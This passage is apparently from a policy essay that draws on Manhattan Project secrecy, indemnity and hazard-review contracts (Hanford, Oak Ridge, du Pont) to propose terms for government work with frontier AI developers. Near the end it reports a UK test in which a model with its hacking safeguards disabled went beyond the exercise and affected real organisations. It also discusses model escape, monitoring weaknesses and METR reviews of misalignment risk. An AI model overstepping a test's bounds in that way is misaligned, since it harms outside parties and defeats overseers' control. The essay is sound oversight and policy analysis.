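| A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Which safeguard fails and what it lets through | The exact prompt, until developers have fixed the fault | A prompt warning to other developers |
| The pace of Anthropic's research | The estimate, its uncertainty and any threshold crossed | The training methods behind the speed-up | Publishing the estimate and giving cleared outsiders the evidence |
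| A model escaping from a test | What it reached and how to detect it | The model's weights and training | A warning to the owners of affected networks |

The rule is easy to apply where a warning reveals little about a design, as in the uranium shops. Even there, telling a shop's owner that the metal was radioactive would have nearly identified it, and several harmless-looking warnings can together reveal a secret. The project could have told the owner about the dust and the fire risk and left the radiation hazard to a doctor with security clearance. But the Metallurgical Laboratory's doctors worked for an organisation that needed the slugs, so they would not have met the requirement for someone outside the project.

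Oak Ridge is a harder case because Los Alamos could have sent only a list of maximum quantities, with no explanation. That would have kept more of the bomb secret, but an engineer who later changed a tank or a pipe would not have known whether the old limits still applied. People who run a dangerous process usually need to understand the cause of the hazard as well as the limit, and so do engineers who deploy an AI model and will keep connecting it to new tools.

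METR's assessment is the hardest case because the evidence for the hazard was also the commercial secret. No wording could have let the public check the conclusion without also revealing the methods to rivals. The rule therefore requires only that the conclusion be public and that more than one qualified outsider check it confidentially. A second reviewer matters because METR could have misread ambiguous evidence in good faith.

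A developer could also avoid redactions by leaving awkward evidence out of a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to judge in Anthropic's February report. But that report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. The duty should therefore cover safety claims in any document. For each claim, the developer would list its evidence, mark what it had withheld and explain why.

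A developer that decides alone what counts as a hazard will be tempted to call everything a design secret. Under patent secrecy, any one of four agencies could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Hazard information needs the opposite default. One qualified reviewer should be able to order a warning to the people exposed, and a developer that objects should have to appeal. Appeals would have to be quick, perhaps a matter of days. Restrictions should also expire unless someone renews them, as peacetime patent secrecy orders have had to since Congress rewrote the law in 1951.

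### Internal models, evaluators and whistleblowers

Many testing arrangements begin when a company prepares to release a model, so they miss models that the company keeps for its own use. Workers in the uranium shops faced a hazard as soon as they switched on the machines, before Hanford received any slugs. An AI model can likewise break into a network, or help to train a badly flawed successor, even if it is never released to customers.

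This gap already matters in Britain. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute. In late November a member of Parliament asked ministers about the company's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The government replied on 3 December that the institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That is reassuring about models meant for public release, but it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. A contract should require the developer to tell a cleared tester about such a model, and let the tester examine it, before the developer's staff start using it widely. The model's existence can stay secret from everyone else.

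Cleared evaluators need enough access to find what the developer has not thought to show them. Anthropic has moved in this direction, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). Such access is valuable, but the company can narrow it if it is voluntary. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. A government contract could set the scope of the review in advance and stop the developer from ending it early or barring the evaluator because of an unwelcome finding.

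A government can also use its control of clearances to shut out evaluators, as the Army shut most of OSRD out of fission research. If an AI project becomes classified, its outside evaluators should keep their clearances unless a security officer who does not report to the project's managers finds a specific reason to withdraw them. Evaluators should also have the right, as METR does, to tell readers that material is missing and whether it affected the findings. A classified project may need to limit that notice to cleared readers, but everyone who relies on the evaluation should know if their version is incomplete.

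Employees will sometimes notice a hazard before any evaluator does. But they are likely to have signed confidentiality agreements, and on classified work they may commit a crime by telling the wrong person. During the war, an inventor under a secrecy order could petition for permission to show the invention to named, reliable people in order to develop or manufacture it. An employee worried about an imminent danger cannot wait for a decision on a petition, and would have to send it through the people with the most reason to refuse.

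The contract should instead give staff standing permission to report hazards, including secret details, to a cleared office outside both the company and the agency that sponsors the work. It should bar the developer from punishing anyone who makes such a report in good faith. The same protection should cover subcontractors' staff, who may know the least about the project and be closest to the danger. The office will also need the right to request records from other parts of the project, because an employee in one compartment may see only something odd, such as a container of liquid that the plant's rules treat as safe.

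## Deciding who pays if the work causes harm

Even when everyone gets a proper warning, dangerous research will sometimes injure people or destroy property. Normally the injured person sues the contractor, which pays from its own funds or its insurance. A government can change this with an indemnity, a promise to pay the contractor's losses. The injured person can still sue, but taxpayers cover the cost. The government can also limit liability, which restricts what the injured person can claim and leaves them with part of the loss. The wartime government gave du Pont an extremely broad indemnity for the plutonium plant at Hanford.

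### A fee of one dollar

Du Pont was a chemical manufacturer with no experience of nuclear work. By September 1943 researchers had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, according to a hazard memorandum, *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, but du Pont had to build a plant that would make about a pound a day. The final contract estimated that the plant would cost about $329 million to design and build, and roughly $45 million more to operate for the first year. Time's *how to make a buck* later gave the plant's cost as $350 million.

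Du Pont accepted a fee of one dollar for this work. The company was still sensitive about its image after being accused of profiteering in the First World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Groves recalled in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025), that du Pont's president wanted no profit and no patent rights, and that the dollar was included purely for legal reasons. The company kept its existing patents and secret processes, and licensed the government to use them only inside the plant. In return for giving up any reward, du Pont wanted to be certain that the project could not cost it anything.

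The government promised to cover loss or damage "of any kind and for any cause whatsoever" connected with the work, including deaths, injuries and legal costs. It would also take over the defence of any lawsuit. The only exception was harm that the government could prove came directly from bad faith or wilful misconduct by a corporate officer, such as the president, a vice-president or the treasurer. The promise therefore still covered harm caused by careless or reckless employees below that level, such as engineers and foremen.

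Federal officials generally may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so they needed special authority to make an open-ended promise. They used the First War Powers Act of December 1941, which let the President authorise war contracts without regard to other contracting laws. In the contract, the Secretary of War recorded his finding that du Pont would otherwise be unwilling to take the risks or do the work.

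An older du Pont contract shows why this authority mattered. In 1940 the company agreed to build and run an ordnance plant at Morgantown, West Virginia, under another very broad indemnity, described in Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003). Decades later it asked the government to reimburse its cleanup costs there. A trial court ruled in 2002 that officials had lacked the power to make such an open-ended promise. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2004, relying on a 1944 law about settling war contracts, but du Pont had to spend years in court to enforce the promise.

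Accounts differ on whether du Pont's letter contract for Hanford dates from 1 or 21 December 1942. Aerospace Corporation, which quotes the letter, gives 1 December. But Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, wrote on 15 December that the negotiators had only "about reached an agreement" with the operating firm. Groves mentions a new letter of intent, drawn up after du Pont turned down a profit. There were therefore probably two letters, although this does not prove that the second dates from 21 December. The final contract followed on 6 November 1943 and was retroactive to 3 October 1942, the day du Pont agreed to design the chemical separation plant.

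### Insurers without access or risk

In his report, Bush asked Roosevelt to authorise the indemnity. He argued that the government should carry the risk because he thought there was a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area. He also expected people to bring claims many years later that would be hard to disprove, even if they were weak. Roosevelt initialled his approval on a letter from Bush, and du Pont received a copy.

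Groves thought ordinary insurance was impossible. Insurers spread a large risk among many firms, so the Army would have had to tell all of them about the plant. Even then, nobody could have estimated how likely an accident was, how far the damage would reach or when illnesses would appear. He was thinking of the workers who painted watch dials with luminous paint during the First World War, because the paint's effects took years to show.

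The Army still wanted insurance companies to handle routine claims. According to the Manhattan District's history of its insurance programme, early information suggested that a disaster at Hanford might affect towns such as Yakima and Walla Walla, and planners considered injuries to people living up to 150 miles away. Travelers Insurance wrote a policy covering up to $10 million for deaths and injuries, but the government put up $10.5 million to back it. Travelers received $12,000 a year plus a fee for each claim, and it could not lose money. By October 1945 the policy had produced 696 claims costing about $55,000, and three-quarters of the claims concerned vehicles.

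This arrangement also removed the outside safety check that insurers would have provided at an ordinary chemical works. Insurers normally inspect a factory to set the premium, and send engineers to suggest safer methods. Here they had no money at stake, and the Manhattan District barred them from doing either. It also decided which accidents they could investigate. After toxic gas escaped in a building at Oak Ridge and sent more than a dozen workers to hospital, the Army investigated the incident itself and told the insurer to pay. The insurer paid, but it learned nothing that would have helped it prevent another leak.

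### Injured workers and their families

OSRD's contract researchers had much weaker protection than du Pont. *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices* (Kline and Dexter, 2016) reports that OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths connected with its work by the end of May 1943. One of the dead was Carl Sanborn, a Caltech employee who was mixing explosive powder for an anti-submarine rocket in June 1942 when it ignited. Another Caltech employee had died of burns in the same programme less than three months earlier. Congress did not pass a law for the relief of Sanborn's dependants until January 1948.

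The delay came partly from the contracting method itself. A week before Sanborn's accident, two Navy airships had collided during a test of underwater flares, killing twelve people, including five scientists. Universities paid the scientists, so the law that compensated federal employees did not cover their families. Bush sent Congress a bill treating four of the men as federal employees, and Roosevelt signed it in March 1944. (The fifth had insurance that officials considered adequate.)

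Insurance could also fail when a person's work changed. Samuel Ruben, a chemist at Berkeley, died in 1943 after a vial of phosgene, a poison gas, shattered in front of him. He had no insurance for extra-hazardous work because his earlier research had involved a non-toxic gas. OSRD lobbied for several of the families, but families should not have had to depend on its officials' goodwill and on Congress finding time to pass a special law.

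The Hanford contract acknowledged that nobody could fully protect the operating staff from the plant's unusual hazards. The Manhattan District and some contractors therefore set up a benefit plan that paid up to $10,000 for disability or death. The plan covered only hazards listed in a secret letter, the District Engineer had to approve each claim, and coverage ended ten years after the work ended. Workers could hardly claim for a hazard that nobody had told them about, and many radiation-induced cancers take longer than ten years to appear.

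Tennessee's compensation law excluded diseases caused by prolonged exposure, so workers who thought the work had made them ill had to sue. About twenty suits were pending in 1946. The Army feared that open trials would reveal secrets, so it set up a board, chaired by an intelligence officer, to recommend whether to settle a case, fight it or allow a trial without classified evidence. None of the suits had gone to trial by the end of the year. A settlement could pay the worker and protect the secret, but it left other workers without a public finding about what had caused the illness.

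Congress did not create a general remedy until 2000, when it passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act. The Act offered $150,000 and medical care to nuclear weapons workers with certain illnesses, and a 2004 amendment added up to $250,000 for contractors' staff. The programme had paid more than $20 billion by 2023. Most of this relates to the decades after the war rather than to the Manhattan Project, but nobody setting up a fund in 1943 could have anticipated costs on this scale.

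People outside the plants also waited a long time. Hanford released radioactive iodine into the air in its early years. From 1990, thousands of people who had lived downwind sued du Pont, General Electric (which took over the plant in 1946) and other contractors. The government paid for the companies' defence under their indemnities, and the last cases ended in 2015. Bush had worried that weak claims would be hard to disprove, but people with good claims also struggled to prove, decades later, what had made them ill.

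### Subcontractors and later owners

The University of Chicago received an indemnity like du Pont's when the Army took over its contract. The university extended this protection to its subcontractors through the same article that bound them to terms they could not see. Du Pont bought most of its uranium machining through purchase orders. Aerospace Corporation could find only one of the relevant orders, which was one page long, and had to argue that du Pont's own contract implied an indemnity for these suppliers. The small shops that machined the uranium therefore had the weakest written protection.

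Some of the shops that machined uranium during the war had closed by the time anyone checked their buildings for contamination. Baker Brothers of Toledo, which had machined much of the early uranium, later went out of business and sold its machines at auction. A 1981 survey found radioactive contamination in two buildings on the site, though no immediate danger. In 1967, a clothing manufacturer bought another former uranium shop in Springdale, Pennsylvania, apparently without knowing about the wartime work. The Energy Department cleaned up several of these sites in the 1990s. People cannot make a claim if they do not know that a hazard or an indemnity exists, so the government should keep its own list of the sites and firms it has promised to protect.

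### Price-Anderson and present law

Private nuclear power raised the same problem in peacetime. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor operator had to buy as much insurance as the market offered, then $60 million. The government would pay up to $500 million more, and the act capped liability at the combined amount. Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the industry. A large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. An operator therefore has a financial reason to care whether its competitors run their plants safely.

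The Energy Department's contractors still have terms much like du Pont's. Under *Nuclear Indemnification of DOE Contractors*, they pay no fee for their nuclear indemnity and normally may not buy private insurance for the same risk. The indemnity also covers anyone else who may be liable for the accident, so subcontractors are protected even if their own agreements contain no indemnity article. Since 1988 the department has also been able to fine these contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, even when nobody is hurt. The indemnity does not cover these fines.

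Congress turned the wartime method into a standing power with Public Law 85-804 of 1958. Under this law and a related executive order, defence agencies can indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. The standard clause still excludes wilful misconduct and bad faith by the contractor's principal officials.

The Pentagon has a narrower power to indemnify research contractors under 10 U.S.C. 3861. Its purchasing rules (DFARS, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*) require officials to define the specific "unusually hazardous" risk, get the definition approved and put it in the contract. The harm must come directly from performing that contract, and the government pays only what insurance or other sources do not. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a similar clause, VAAR's *Indemnification of Contractor* (2018), which requires the contractor to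 carry either the most insurance it can buy or a lower amount set by the department.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Du Pont at Hanford | Nearly any loss connected with the work | Government |
| Pentagon research contracts | Risks named in the contract | Insurance or other sources, where they exist |
| Veterans Affairs hazardous research | Risks named in the contract | Contractor's insurance or other required funds |
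| Energy Department nuclear contractors | Nuclear accidents | Government |
| Commercial reactors | Nuclear accidents | Operator's insurer, then all reactor operators |

The duty to define the risk helps with safety as well as budgeting, because someone has to write down what could go wrong before the work begins. For an AI contract, "harm from advanced AI" would be too vague, while "damage to outside networks by a model that escapes during tests ordered under this contract" would be workable. That definition would exclude harm from the developer's commercial products, but the tested model and the commercial one may share the same weights. The contract should therefore identify the tests and the model version, or the parties will argue later about which model caused the damage.

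### Whether indemnity makes contractors careless

The usual objection to indemnities is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Du Pont's terms seem to be a clear example, since the company would have paid no damages even for gross negligence by its engineers. But it still had its reputation and its employees' lives to protect, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved with its own money at risk.

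Pressure to work fast may have weakened care at least as much as protection from damages. In May 1944 a flamethrower that Standard Oil was testing for OSRD exploded and killed four men. Investigators found that its pressure vessel was badly welded and did not meet industry standards. An OSRD memorandum nevertheless called the accident an unfortunate mishap of the kind that could happen in dangerous research at an accelerated pace. Bush had earlier told Caltech that striving for perfect safety would make it impossible to work as fast as the war required. A contractor might have checked the vessel more carefully if it had faced ruinous damages, or if its sponsor had allowed it more time.

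Defenders of indemnity reply that firms would otherwise refuse the work. The Secretary of War's finding supports them, although he had to make a finding like this to use his emergency powers, and du Pont had good reason to encourage it. The company's conduct in peacetime is better evidence. According to Time, it accepted the same terms, including the one-dollar fee, when it agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant. It clearly thought it needed full protection after 1942 as well.

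They also argue that a firm facing huge claims will hide its accidents. This is plausible, but an indemnity may only shift the motive to hide them from the firm to the government. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission also used secrecy to avoid lawsuits. Whoever pays the claims should therefore not control the accident records.

A layered scheme is meant to preserve some of a firm's incentive to prevent harm without making it risk everything. Suppose an AI developer is running a hacking test for the government, with a 2 per cent chance that the model escapes and does $400 million of damage to other companies' networks. Better isolation would halve that chance but cost the developer $3 million, which the contract does not repay. The expected damage would fall from $8 million to $4 million, so the isolation is worth buying.

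| | Full indemnity | Layered, free government cover | Layered, government charges for its cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Nothing | First $50 million | First $50 million |
| Private insurer pays | Nothing | Next $150 million | Next $150 million |
| Government pays | $400 million | Last $200 million | Last $200 million |
| Fall in developer's expected loss | $0 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
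| Fall in insurance premium | $0 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Fall in government fee | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| Total saving from isolation | $0 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Worth $3 million to the developer? | No | No | Yes |

In this example, making the developer bear the first loss is not enough to make it buy the isolation. Its share of the loss is too small, and because the government cover is free, half the benefit of the isolation does not reduce the developer's costs. The developer buys the isolation only when the government charges a fee that reflects the risk. Even then, the premium and the fee fall only if the insurer and the government can check that the isolation works. An insurer could not have checked this under wartime secrecy, so even the developer in the last column would have saved too little to justify buying it.

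The calculation leaves out reputation and assumes everyone knows the odds, which nobody does for a new kind of model. If officials know a precaution is worthwhile, they can require it and reimburse the cost. A layered scheme is most useful for precautions that only the developer would think of. The first layer also has to match what the firm can afford, because a large developer could manage a $50 million loss, but the same loss could bankrupt a small testing company before it had paid the victims.

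### Proposals for AI

Cristian Trout has proposed borrowing from nuclear law for AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and should have to carry insurance. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove negligence. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he suggests that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk, much as in the last column of the table. The fee would be hard to set. Trout would survey experts, but they disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a fee based on a poor estimate could be almost meaningless.

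Private insurers are divided over whether to cover AI. In 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. The same year a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began to combine insurance for AI agents with technical audits. Such audits would allow the kind of inspection that insurers could not make at the Manhattan District's plants. But insurers have long records of car crashes and factory fires and almost none of large AI accidents, so they will probably price ordinary errors better than catastrophes.

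Of two federal bills introduced in 2025, one would reduce AI developers' liability and the other would expand it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish technical documentation. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Offering legal protection in exchange for disclosure is a sensible principle for a contract too, but under the RISE Act a victim could lose a claim against the developer without gaining one against the government.

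Most of the indemnities that AI developers have publicised protect the customer. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. A government agency cannot indemnify a developer just by accepting its standard terms, because federal purchasing rules make an unauthorised promise to indemnify a vendor unenforceable. A developer that wants protection like du Pont's has to get it under a specific law.

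### Terms for an AI developer

An AI developer has a much weaker case for full protection than du Pont had. Du Pont made no profit, relied on the government's technical data and could not tell insurers what it was building. A frontier developer hopes to profit from its models, usually understands them better than the government does and can show an insurer its safety tests in confidence. The government can reasonably expect such a company to bear a substantial first loss.

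The developer has a stronger case for government protection when it takes a risk at the government's request. For example, officials may ask it to remove a model's safeguards to test how well the model can attack a network. The model could then break into outside networks, as models have already done during tests. If the developer follows an agreed test plan and the model still escapes, the government should pay for most of the damage. The developer should lose that protection if it departs from the plan.

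Victims should be paid even if the developer loses its protection. A hospital whose computers stop working cannot wait for money while the government and the developer argue over a test plan. The government could pay proven claims first and then recover the money from a developer that had broken the terms or hidden a known hazard. The same fund should cover subcontractors and everyone working on the project, whoever employs them and whatever they are working on at the time, so that their families do not need a special law to be compensated.

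The period for making claims should be long enough to cover harm that appears late. Damage from a network attack may be obvious within days, but a stolen copy of a model could cause harm years after the contract ends. Investigators would need the old test logs to trace that harm, so the developer should have to keep them for as long as claims remain possible and deposit a copy with an organization that would not have to pay those claims.

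## Building technical safety review into the contract

Du Pont's indemnity at Hanford came with a written account of the plant's risks, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. Du Pont, the federal government and the University of Chicago agreed on the text in September 1943, shortly before Du Pont signed its final contract. The memorandum describes the process, its unknowns and the worst accident that could happen, and ends with a signature block for each party.

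By then du Pont had been designing the plant for months, but construction of the first reactor did not start until October, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. There was still time to change the plans. Both contractors had a reason to stress the dangers because they were getting indemnities. The government, which would have to pay for any disaster, had no such reason, but it accepted the same text.

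### The process and its worst accident

Hanford's reactors were graphite blocks about 36 feet high. Each was to hold 200 tons of uranium in 1,500 aluminium tubes, and some of the uranium would slowly turn into plutonium, giving off enormous heat. River water flowing through a gap of less than a tenth of an inch around the uranium had to carry that heat away. About 30,000 gallons would pass through each reactor every minute, with only 400 gallons inside at any moment. Water and aluminium both absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so the designers could not simply widen the channels or thicken the metal.

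The memorandum traces what would happen if this cooling failed:

1. The water stops for a few seconds, and the control rods and automatic shutdown devices fail or act too slowly.
2. Within three seconds, the water in the central tubes starts to boil, and the boiling spreads outwards.
3. Steam pushes the remaining water out of the tubes. With less water to absorb neutrons, the reaction speeds up and produces more heat.
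4. About five seconds after the central tubes empty, the outermost ones do too. The temperature in the centre passes the melting points of aluminium and uranium, and then their boiling points.
5. The metal vaporises, bursts the pile and catches fire in the air. Radioactive smoke kills or injures people until the wind has diluted it.

A steam explosion might stop this sequence early by knocking the uranium and graphite out of position, or it might scatter radioactive fragments. The scientists believed that rising temperature would slow the reaction before the uranium melted, but had found this hard to test far from normal operating temperatures. Even if they were right, the thin aluminium jackets around the uranium would melt much sooner, and burning uranium could set fire to 1,500 tons of graphite. In 1986 a graphite reactor at Chernobyl exploded and burned after a similar runaway, in which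 steam replaced water that had been absorbing neutrons.

This description is far more useful than a general warning about radiation because an engineer could see from it which devices had to fail, how many seconds each had to respond, and which reassuring belief had little evidence behind it.

### What nobody knew

Researchers had made their four-millionths of a pound of plutonium in particle accelerators, not in a pile. So the chemists had to develop the separation process with unrepresentative material, and could not test it at anything close to the radioactivity the plant would produce. Du Pont was building a pilot plant, but it would run at no more than 0.4 per cent of the capacity of one Hanford pile, and the company had to design the full plant before it could learn much from the pilot.

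Du Pont stated its discomfort in the memorandum, saying that its experience with chemical plants would have led it to expect more intermediate steps, each lasting longer. The memorandum also recorded the government's reason for skipping them. The government thought enemy countries were probably working on the same weapon and knew of no defence except being able to use it in return. Readers could therefore see which precaution the parties had given up and why.

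They also agreed that "no precautions will guarantee safety", particularly because such an undeveloped process could have unforeseen dangers. So they relied on distance as well as equipment. The site's specifications allowed no main railway or highway within ten miles of a pile or separation plant, and no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty. The government was buying about 195 square miles for the operating area and leasing another 400 around it, and the piles would be six or seven miles apart. Pasco and Yakima, the nearest towns of any size, were 33 and 36 miles from the nearest pile.

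Distance is a good precaution against unknown accidents because it helps protect people even when no one has predicted the cause. But the plant also needed a river, electricity, railways and thousands of workers, and the parties conceded that the site was a compromise. No one signed the contract on behalf of Pasco or Yakima, and secrecy kept residents of both towns from learning what the plant nearby was.

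### Concurrence before action

The memorandum required the University of Chicago to review every remaining major technical decision and the essential details of du Pont's operating plans for the plant. The university had to concur before du Pont acted, which gave it more power than a right to comment would have.

The Chicago scientists were as new to factories as du Pont was to nuclear work. Crawford Greenewalt, the engineer who was du Pont's liaison with Chicago, later said that the people there "had not the remotest concept" of how to build such a plant. According to Nuclear News (2018), du Pont designed the pilot plant and was clearly in charge, while the Chicago laboratory checked the design and was responsible for the physics and chemistry.

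The university was an expert and very well-informed reviewer, but it was not independent. It had developed much of the process it was reviewing, the Army was paying for its work, and it was due to operate the pilot plant. A finding that the process was too dangerous would have gone against its own research and its sponsor's wishes.

The university's power to stop the work was also unclear, because the memorandum has no procedure for a refusal and the university was to carry out its reviews at the government's request. General Groves could probably have overruled the university, or persuaded it to agree by citing the German threat. The strength of a concurrence rule depends on what the parties agree will happen if the reviewer refuses.

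### Xenon and the spare channels

One of the unknowns in the memorandum was whether by-products of the reaction would "poison" a pile by absorbing too many neutrons. This happened a year later, in late September 1944. Soon after the first Hanford reactor started up, its power fell until it shut down. It recovered after a pause, then failed again. The physicist John Wheeler identified the cause from the timing. By his account, he looked for a substance that decayed into a poison, with lifetimes that matched the stops and starts, and found iodine decaying into xenon.

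Du Pont had already installed 2,004 channels instead of 1,500, and filling the extra ones with uranium made the reaction strong enough to overcome the xenon. Greenewalt, in Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, called the extra capacity "the thing that saved us". A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* puts steady operation at around 1,950 channels. If that is right, the reactor needed about 450 of its 504 spare channels, and a much smaller margin would not have been enough.

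Accounts differ over who deserves credit. The letter credits a du Pont engineer, Worthington, who followed the ordinary practice of adding a third to a chemical plant's capacity. Babcock, a du Pont scientist whose recollections the Nuclear Museum published, says he and George Graves warned a manager that the planned reactor would probably miss its design power. They had to hurry because the shield blocks were about to leave for Hanford. Another of the museum's profiles says Graves acted at Wheeler's urging, but Graves himself said there was "some mythology" about the tubes. These accounts are compatible, since several people may have wanted a margin for different reasons.

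None of them gives the main credit to the university's formal review. According to Atomic Archive, some scientists even complained that du Pont was too cautious. The concurrence rule at least left the contractor free to be more careful than the experts thought necessary, and that freedom is worth preserving in any such clause.

Xenon was also mainly a threat to production, because xenon poisoning shuts a reactor down without sending radioactive smoke towards Yakima. The episode is good evidence for building in a margin against unknowns, including effects too weak to notice at small scale, as xenon's was, but it is much weaker evidence that the arrangement protected people.

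### The iodine releases

The memorandum called for storing used uranium under water for two months before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. In the first few years, the operators often waited only a few days because of what the National Academies call the urgency of recovering plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released gases, including iodine-131, through the plant's stacks. The iodine settled on the land and entered food.

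Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every 8.04 days, so the length of storage made an enormous difference.

| Time in storage | Iodine-131 remaining |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 65% |
| 30 days | 7.5% |
| 60 days, as planned in 1943 | 0.6% |
| 180 days, roughly the later practice | 0.00002% |

Fuel stored for five days therefore contained over a hundred times as much iodine-131 as fuel stored for the planned two months. The official dose reconstruction, summarised in ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, put the total release of radioactive iodine at 740,000 curies, with most of the iodine-131 escaping between 1944 and 1951. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) According to the National Academies, researchers judged that iodine-131 accounted for more than 90 per cent of the effective radiation dose from Hanford.

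The memorandum does not mention iodine. It names xenon as the main radioactive gas known to come from the planned separation process, and describes a plan to dilute it in the air. The planners wanted the two months of storage mainly to make the fuel less radioactive in general and to let neptunium, a troublesome element, turn into plutonium. If the operators had kept to the plan, the storage would also have removed nearly all the iodine-131.

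Under the concurrence rule, the university should have reviewed the shorter storage before du Pont adopted it. Either it did so and accepted a large departure from a plan it had helped write, or the rule failed on the change that probably mattered most to people nearby. The explosion that the parties had described so carefully never happened, and the harm came from speeding up a routine step. A hazard memorandum should therefore treat its safety procedures as fixed until the reviewers agree to change them, even when the original reason for a procedure seems to have gone. The procedure may be preventing a harm that nobody has identified.

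### What government testers of AI can see

A frontier AI developer usually fills the roles of both du Pont and Chicago. It invents the training process and runs it, so a second opinion has to come from outside the company.

In August 2024 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar access. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither gives the institute a right like Chicago's to concur before the next step.

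The access can still be deep. In one British test, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally limit how much its general-release models help with hacking, because testers cannot measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

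Anthropic was writing about its own model, but the institute had itself already disclosed the incident on 4 August. The institute's hacking tests had internet access as standard at the time, a practice it has since changed. A signed description of the worst possible accident might have prompted someone to ask why the test needed a live connection. Reviewers can also create hazards, so a memorandum has to cover their tests as well as the developer's work.

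Testers who have a model for a few weeks can learn a good deal about how it behaves, but much less about how the company trained it, how staff use it internally or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Reviewers need access to the company as well as the model to judge those things.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports on its own risks come closer to the Hanford memorandum. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages and covers three main threats: models acting on aims their developers did not intend (misalignment), AI automating research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment into numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists reasons the argument might be wrong,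 including that a model's abilities might change suddenly with scale, much as the effect of xenon at larger scale surprised the Hanford physicists.

The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review may catch mistakes, but a model can hardly judge independently whether models like it are safe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report's evidence could rule out misalignment with any confidence, and they doubted Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's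 monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A finding of "low risk" that depends on a model's limits may no longer hold once the company trains a better model. A government that signed a contract because of that finding would need to know this, or it might keep relying on the finding after it had stopped being valid.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly light, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It did neither, and they say its comments did not change their conclusions. Still, an evaluator who knows the company under review can block a report may choose gentler words from the start, and nobody outside could detect that.

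In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on what Anthropic's February report said about AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Finding this small error required a reviewer who could see the data and had no stake in the result.

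The employee-level access that Anthropic announced on 15 October came with better terms. Six METR employees now work in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require some redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

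Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. He also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

Gyges is right about authority, but METR compares well with the University of Chicago on independence because it did not invent the technology it reviews. METR's staff can also compare one company's precautions with another's, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Chicago's advantage was a written rule requiring du Pont to get the university's agreement first. A government contract could combine independence with authority by giving an evaluator like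 METR, or a better-staffed public body, a right of concurrence that the developer cannot withdraw.

### An outline for a frontier model

A hazard memorandum for a frontier model could follow the Hanford text fairly closely.

| Part | Hanford, 1943 | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for haste | Enemies thought to be working on the same weapon | The deadline, who set it and the evidence about any rival |
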